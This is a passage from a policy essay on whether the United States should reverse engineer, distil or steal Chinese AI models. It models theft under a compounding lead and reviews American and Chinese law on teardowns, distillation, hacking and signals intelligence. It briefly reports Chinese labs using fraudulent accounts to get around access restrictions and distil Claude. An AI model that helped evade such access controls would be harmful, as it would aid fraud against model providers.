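With the original figures and c = 1, an s of 0.5 doubles the settled gap from 6 points to 12. If s is as large as c, the gap never settles, because the lead grows faster than copying can shrink it. The next table shows the effect of a single complete theft, with s set to 1.5 in the right-hand column. Apart from the theft, the follower copies at c = 1 in both columns.

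| | Ordinary lead | Compounding lead |
|---|---|---|
| Gap today | 6 | 6 |
| Gap in one year, no theft | 6 | 17.7 |
| Gap in one year, theft today | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| Gap in two years, no theft | 6 | 36.9 |
| Gap in two years, theft today | 5.2 | 20.6 |

Under ordinary conditions, the benefit of the theft fades from 6 points at the start to 2.2 after a year and 0.8 after two. If the lead compounds, the benefit grows to 9.9 points after a year and 16.3 after two, because the thief also gets a model that is better at AI research. If the same theft happened a year later, the follower would find it harder to use what it stole and would already have fallen much further behind.

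Nobody knows how large s is. Since 2024, the American lead over China has varied between about 3 and 11 points without growing steadily, which is some evidence that s has been smaller than c. But for most of that period people did nearly all the labs' research, so this is weak evidence about a time when AI does the research.

Carter's rule would also fail for an AI that does research, because its skill would be in its weights. A thief could copy that skill exactly, including the parts that no human engineer could have put into words. The closest precedent may be the oldest theft in this literature, in the sixth century, when two monks smuggled silkworm eggs out of China for the Byzantine emperor Justinian. The eggs could produce more silkworms, and China soon lost its monopoly on silk, according to the American Economic Association.

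As long as China is short of chips, the shortage would also limit how fast a Chinese lead could compound. An American lab that caught up could run many more copies of its AI, and its own advantage could then compound instead.

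## Law, policy and the ability to carry it out

Stokes's phrase "reverse engineer or steal" covers ways of copying Chinese AI that American law treats very differently. An engineer may legally take apart a Unitree robot. It is unclear whether a start-up may legally train its model on Qwen4-Max's answers against Alibaba's terms. A spy who copies Alibaba's weights commits a crime unless he works for the US government.

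| Activity | American law | Chinese law |
|---|---|---|
| Taking apart a product bought in the open | Lawful, subject to patents and copyright | Lawful on much the same terms |
| Training on a service's answers against its terms | Breach of contract, and possibly a crime | Unsettled, though fake accounts may be illegal |
| Breaking in, or paying an insider for files | A crime for companies, but not for US intelligence agencies | A crime |

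### Taking apart what anyone can buy

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue anyone who acquires it by improper means. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic espionage and persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy, but not reverse engineering or independent discovery. Every state's trade secret law also allows reverse engineering, even of products made by secret methods, according to *Reverse Engineering* (2017), part of an American Bar Association handbook.

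Trade secret liability depends on how the copier actually got the information. The Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 1136 Defenses* explains that a defendant who stole a secret can't defend himself by arguing that he could have reverse engineered it. A company that hacked Unitree for its motor drawings could not excuse the theft by pointing out that a teardown shows how the motors are wound. Unitree could also sue over a cloned part that it had patented in the United States, and copyright law restricts breaking digital locks such as the encryption on the G1's files.

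Published models raise fewer legal problems. Information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret, and Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights online. An American lab has to follow Moonshot's licence, but trade secret law doesn't stop it from studying the files.

China's rule is similar. In a 2020 interpretation on trade secrets, the Supreme People's Court told judges not to treat reverse engineering as an infringement if the product came from a public source, but it denied this defence to anyone who had first obtained the secret improperly. An American firm that buys a Huawei phone in a shop and sends it to a teardown laboratory faces fairly low legal risk in both countries.

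### Training on answers against the seller's terms

A customer who trains a competing model on a service's answers breaks a contract if the terms forbid it. The seller can close the account and sue. It is uncertain whether the customer has also committed a crime. Lohn told Congress's China commission that it was unclear whether distillation fell under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, or under copyright law or the law on economic espionage.

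Trade secret law is an awkward fit for distillation, because a company that sells its model's answers to the public is hardly keeping them secret. The company has a stronger claim over reasoning that it deliberately hides. The buyer's honesty also matters, because misrepresentation is an improper means of acquiring a secret. A lab that opened thousands of accounts under false names would therefore face more legal risk than one that paid under its own name and ignored the terms of service. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* suggests that computer crime law may suit the campaigns against Claude better, because the operators used fraudulent accounts to get around access restrictions. But American prosecutors would struggle to enforce an indictment against someone in China.

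Prosecutors have some encouragement to pursue model copying. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says that a presidential order of June 2026 makes AI-facilitated cybercrime a priority for the Justice Department, under the laws on computer crime, identity fraud and wire fraud. Fake accounts might count as fraud, but the order's wording suggests it is aimed at criminals who use AI as a tool rather than those who copy it. In April senators introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Lohn doubted that the bill was strong enough to deter theft, though he thought it might help to make the practice explicitly illicit.

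Under the plan in Just Security, the government would act without waiting for Congress. It would first restrict exports to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, then impose sanctions on the people who ran the campaigns, and cut the companies off from the American financial system if they continued. A Western lab that distilled a Chinese model would face none of these measures. It would mainly risk being sued and losing its accounts.

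American developers also trained their models on material scraped from the internet, sometimes against websites' terms, and Elon Musk called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". A Just Security article argues that the government's national security interest doesn't depend on the companies' innocence. That is a fair answer to the charge of hypocrisy, but Beijing could say the same if a Western lab distilled Qwen4-Max. If Congress made distillation a crime for everyone, the law would also apply to American labs.

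Chinese law might already prohibit some of this conduct. The revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, forbids businesses from using fraud or bypassing technical protections to obtain data that another business lawfully holds. If a Chinese court decided that a model's answers were such data, using fake accounts to collect them would be illegal, even though Chinese officials call distillation a standard technique. American companies with offices or customers in China would face the greatest legal risk.

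### Breaking in

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter someone else's computer without permission, and it has no exception for companies trying to catch up with China. Under the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* and the sections that follow it, people who steal trade secrets for commercial gain, or knowingly receive stolen ones, face up to ten years in prison. A company can be fined up to $5 million or three times what the secret was worth to it, whichever is greater, and that worth includes the research costs it avoided. If a stolen model saved a lab a $400 million training run, the fine could reach $1.2 billion. The wording does not limit this protection to American owners.

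The government has more freedom than a private lab. Trade secret law doesn't prohibit "otherwise lawful activity" by a government body, and the computer crime law exempts the authorised work of intelligence agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA) could therefore break into Alibaba without violating either statute. It's much less clear that a private lab could then legally use the files. Alibaba might sue the lab in an American court, because trade secret law also forbids using a secret you know someone else obtained improperly.

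The US government has recently begun to let private companies hack foreign groups that commit cybercrime against Americans and aren't part of a foreign government. Under a memorandum that President Trump signed on 12 August, vetted companies may enter foreign networks if a government director approves each operation in writing, and the government can require a bond of at least $1 million (Cooper and Chertoff, 2026, *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*).

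A lawyer might argue that a Chinese lab running thousands of fraudulent accounts is such a group, especially because the memorandum presumes that a group has no state ties unless clear intelligence proves otherwise. That would stretch a programme built to disrupt criminals, whose purposes don't include taking a rival's technology. Cooper and Chertoff also point out that no court has directly decided whether the exemption for agencies protects the companies they hire.

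Exemptions under American law give no protection in China. Since 2021, Chinese criminal law has included a separate offence of stealing or buying trade secrets for a foreign organisation, with longer sentences in serious cases. A lab employee recruited by American agents would be most at risk of prosecution.

### The American rule on commercial spying

The United States spies on foreign companies, but it says it doesn't do so to help its own. The Obama administration's *Directive on Signals Intelligence Activities* (2014), issued seven months after the first Snowden leaks, allowed intelligence agencies to collect foreign trade secrets only to protect the national security of the United States or its allies. It ruled out collecting them to give American companies a competitive advantage. A footnote allowed some economic spying, such as looking for breaches of sanctions.

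In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping similarly promised each other that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking, or knowingly support such theft, to give its companies an advantage. Lohn remembers the optimism at the time and now hears much less of it.

President Biden restated the American rule in Executive Order 14086 of October 2022, and a memorandum issued with it revoked most of Obama's directive. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Enhancing Safeguards for United States Signals Intelligence Activities* (2022), keeps both the ban and the exception for national security. It was still in effect in September 2025, eight months into Trump's second term, when the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, published *Review of Policies and Procedures Implementing Enhanced Safeguards for U.S. Signals Intelligence* (2025),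 which examined how the intelligence agencies were complying with it. The order probably still binds them, but a president can change an executive order at any time.

Stealing China's AGI would easily fit the exception if the purpose was to learn what the system could do or to defend against it. The order lists 12 legitimate objectives, and the most relevant are assessing a foreign government's capabilities, protecting against foreign military capabilities and countering cybersecurity threats. Copying a system to use it isn't on the list, although the president can add objectives and keep the additions secret. The agencies must also consider less intrusive sources, including public ones, so they would have no reason to hack Moonshot for weights it has already published.

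The difficulty starts when the files reach a company. Whether the ban applies depends on the purpose of the collection, and officials in both parties describe leadership in AI as a matter of national security. A government lawyer could argue that helping an American lab catch up protects the country and that the lab's profits are a side effect. If that argument succeeded for AI, it could succeed for chips, batteries or aircraft engines, and the rule would prohibit little. China could make the same argument about the 2015 promise.

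Another large gap in the order is that it covers only signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications and data collected from networks. It doesn't cover an agent who persuades an engineer to carry a storage drive out of the building.

### Whether to drop the restraint

Stokes bases his case for theft on China's record. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), by the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, makes the broadest version of the accusation against China, describing a decades-long effort by intelligence services, companies and students.

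Thomas (2025), in *Challenger and Incumbent Tools for U.S.-China Tech Competition*, opposes stealing even though he accepts much of this history. Writing on the legal site Lawfare as a Harvard Law School student, he cited an estimate that Chinese theft of intellectual property cost the American economy $20 billion to $30 billion a year. But the United States has told other countries that it won't hack foreign companies to help its own, partly to persuade them to adopt the same rule, and he thinks retaliation would undermine that effort.

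The best reply to Thomas is that the diplomacy has had little visible success. Anthropic and three American agencies have accused Chinese labs of copying American models on a huge scale, and if only one side keeps the rule, it mainly benefits the other. Stokes could add that the rule already lets the government steal for defence, so his advice would require dropping it only if the results went to companies.

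Thomas makes a good case that, for now, American labs would lose more than they gained in a world where governments openly steal for their companies, because they are ahead and have more worth stealing. Hacking for profit would also weaken American prosecutions of people who do the same for China. Beijing could retaliate outside AI. Just Security considers Chinese controls on critical minerals the most consequential response to American sanctions, and theft could provoke them as well. American robot makers depend on Chinese rare-earth magnets.

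This answer gets weaker if China takes the lead. Thomas's rule of thumb is that countries should build walls where they are winning and bridges where they need to catch up, and a country that is behind gains from loose rules on copying. He makes an exception for hacking because the United States has wider interests than any one technology, but he was writing about leads in fields such as batteries. If a Chinese AGI brought military power or sped up China's research, some presidents would decide that stealing it was worth the diplomatic damage.

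### Lawful ways to get Chinese technology

Thomas proposes copying the methods that Japan and China used to catch up. Japan required IBM and Texas Instruments to share technology with Japanese companies as a condition of selling there and taking their profits home. China has required foreign carmakers to form joint ventures with local partners and hand over know-how. The United States could ask the same of Chinese companies in particular industries, require them to manufacture locally, or give tax breaks to American firms that buy large stakes in Chinese ones.

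Robots suit this approach well. A teardown of a G1 doesn't show how Unitree's suppliers get a new motor ready in weeks, but engineers in a joint factory could learn that by working alongside the people who do it. Chinese robot makers have a reason to agree because their home market is overcrowded. An American partner would have to monitor what the robots transmit, since Mayoral-Vilches found the G1 sending data to outside servers.

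Chinese AI models are harder to acquire, partly because of American policy. Treasury rules that took effect in January 2025 restrict American investment in Chinese AI developers. Full sanctions on Moonshot would probably stop American companies from paying for its models. Thomas warns that as controls multiply, firms give up lawful business to avoid risking penalties, so measures meant to protect a lead in one field can keep the United States from catching up in another.

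His cheapest suggestion is translation. China has about 5,000 academic journals, and only about 12% are available in English. If each of the other 4,400 publishes 150 papers a year, at 10,000 tokens each, an AI model would have to write about 6.6 billion tokens a year to translate them all. That would cost only about $30,000 at Alibaba's price for Qwen4-Max, but people who know the field would still have to find the few papers worth reading.

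All of these methods need some cooperation from China. Local manufacturing rules might breach World Trade Organization treaties, though countries seldom challenge them at the WTO. Beijing could block any purchase that an American tax break encouraged. A robot maker that wanted American customers could share useful skills through a joint venture, but a state-protected AGI developer would have little reason to accept one.

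### Who would do it and who would get the files

Stokes said at an online event after his report came out that agencies including the Department of Defense and the NSA should start working out what intelligence they would need. He compared this to the nuclear age, when policymakers learned the science before making policy. But the people who can tell a valuable training recipe from a useless one mostly work for AI companies. The agencies would have to borrow them, and an engineer who had spent a month reading Alibaba's research notes couldn't forget them after returning to the company. The companies would probably gain some commercial advantage, even if the agencies didn't intend it.

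Deliberately passing the files on would be harder. Thomas notes that the Chinese government may spread foreign technology among Chinese firms, whereas the United States has no government body for doing so. An American company that acquires something valuable normally keeps it from its rivals.

| Who gets the files | What they could do with them | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies only | Measure the system and prepare defences | Little use to the wider economy |
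| A government lab | Run the system for defence and science | Companies have most of the chips and staff |
| One AI company | Put the system to work quickly | A large gift to one competitor |
| Several leading companies | Spread the benefits more widely | More chances of a leak and more legal risk |

The agencies could keep the files without breaking the rule on commercial spying, but they would gain the least from them. Stokes argues that AGI brings little power until someone puts it to work, which is a reason to give it to companies.

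A government lab would be a compromise, since it could hold stolen weights without favouring any company. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. If such a programme started only after the theft, however, the weights would be out of date by the time its facilities were ready.

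The quickest arrangement might be a defence contract. The government would own the copied model, and a company would run it on isolated machines for government work only. That would keep the stated purpose within national security, although the company would still gain experience that its rivals lacked. Congress could let several companies bid and protect the winner from lawsuits. It would need to act in advance, because a model that was only a few months ahead could lose all its value during a few months of argument about liability.

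### How China guards its AI

Beijing can make both lawful copying and theft harder. DeepSeek's researchers reportedly had to hand in their passports, and in early 2025 the authorities reportedly advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Less travel means fewer job offers and fewer chances for foreign agents to approach people abroad. The drawback is that Chinese researchers also lose contact with colleagues in other countries.

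China's commerce ministry keeps a list of technologies that companies can't export or can export only with a licence. In August 2020, while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the ministry added the kind of recommendation technology the app depends on. A sale that included the algorithm then needed Beijing's approval. The ministry could restrict the most capable AI models in the same way. Moonshot and DeepSeek would then need permission to publish the weights of such models, which American companies now download freely.

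Since January 2021 a Chinese government office has been able to review foreign investments that might affect national security, including those in important information technology. An American company that wants a Chinese team and its know-how can't count on avoiding Chinese scrutiny just because the team has moved abroad. After Meta agreed to buy Manus, a maker of AI agents that had moved from China to Singapore, China's commerce ministry announced in January 2026 that it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment.

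Mahmood, who works for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, goes further, saying that China is taking steps towards nationalising its AI industry. Travel advice and export licences fall well short of nationalisation, and Alibaba and Moonshot still have private shareholders. But state control would change the American legal position, because the ban in Executive Order 14086 protects private commercial information, while a body controlled by a foreign government is an ordinary intelligence target. If Beijing took over a lab to keep its AGI safe, the NSA could justify spying on the lab more easily but would probably have much more trouble getting in.
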